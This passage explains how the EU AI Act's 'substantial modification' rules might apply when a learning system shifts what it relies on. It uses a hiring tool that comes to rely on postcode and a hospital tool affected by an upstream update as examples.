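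Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes.

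Neither article mentions what a system relies on. *Article 3*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the definitions, defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A hiring tool that ranks applicants as accurately as before has arguably kept its performance, whatever it now relies on. But Article 3(23) can apply even if performance hasn't changed, because it concerns compliance with requirements that also cover robustness, data governance and human oversight.

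Suppose the tool used to rely on work experience and now relies on postcode, because the two were correlated in the data. Its test accuracy is the same, but it may treat people from some districts unfairly. This change plausibly affects compliance, so it would trigger a new assessment if the provider hadn't planned for it. A switch between two harmless cues probably wouldn't trigger one. A re-description shouldn't either, because it leaves every output the same, though the provider might have to correct any documentation that refers to components by number.

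CERRE proposes that official guidelines should count a change in behaviour as a substantial modification if it significantly affects bias, robustness or interpretability. The rule would then cover many changes in reliance, but the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE's report appeared in June 2026. Some time remains to settle the matter, because the high-risk duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

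The exception for learning systems is harder to apply. A provider might plan to retrain the hiring tool every month and keep its accuracy within one point of the original. The switch to postcodes would stay within that limit. CERRE reads the exception as covering only changes that stay within the original risk assessment, so a new and unfair cue should fall outside it. But nobody would know about the cue without testing for it. The plan could therefore also limit the tool's reliance on such cues, for example by requiring a minimum score on a decorrelated test after each retraining.

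Changes can also reach a system that nobody has modified. In a hospital example from CERRE, a tool that scores patients' surgical risk receives a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. Another tool uses those scores to set alarm thresholds for ward patients. It may now receive scores outside the range its provider validated it on, and its warnings may get worse. An inspection record that listed only the ward tool's own version would still look current, so the record also has to name the version of the risk-scoring tool.
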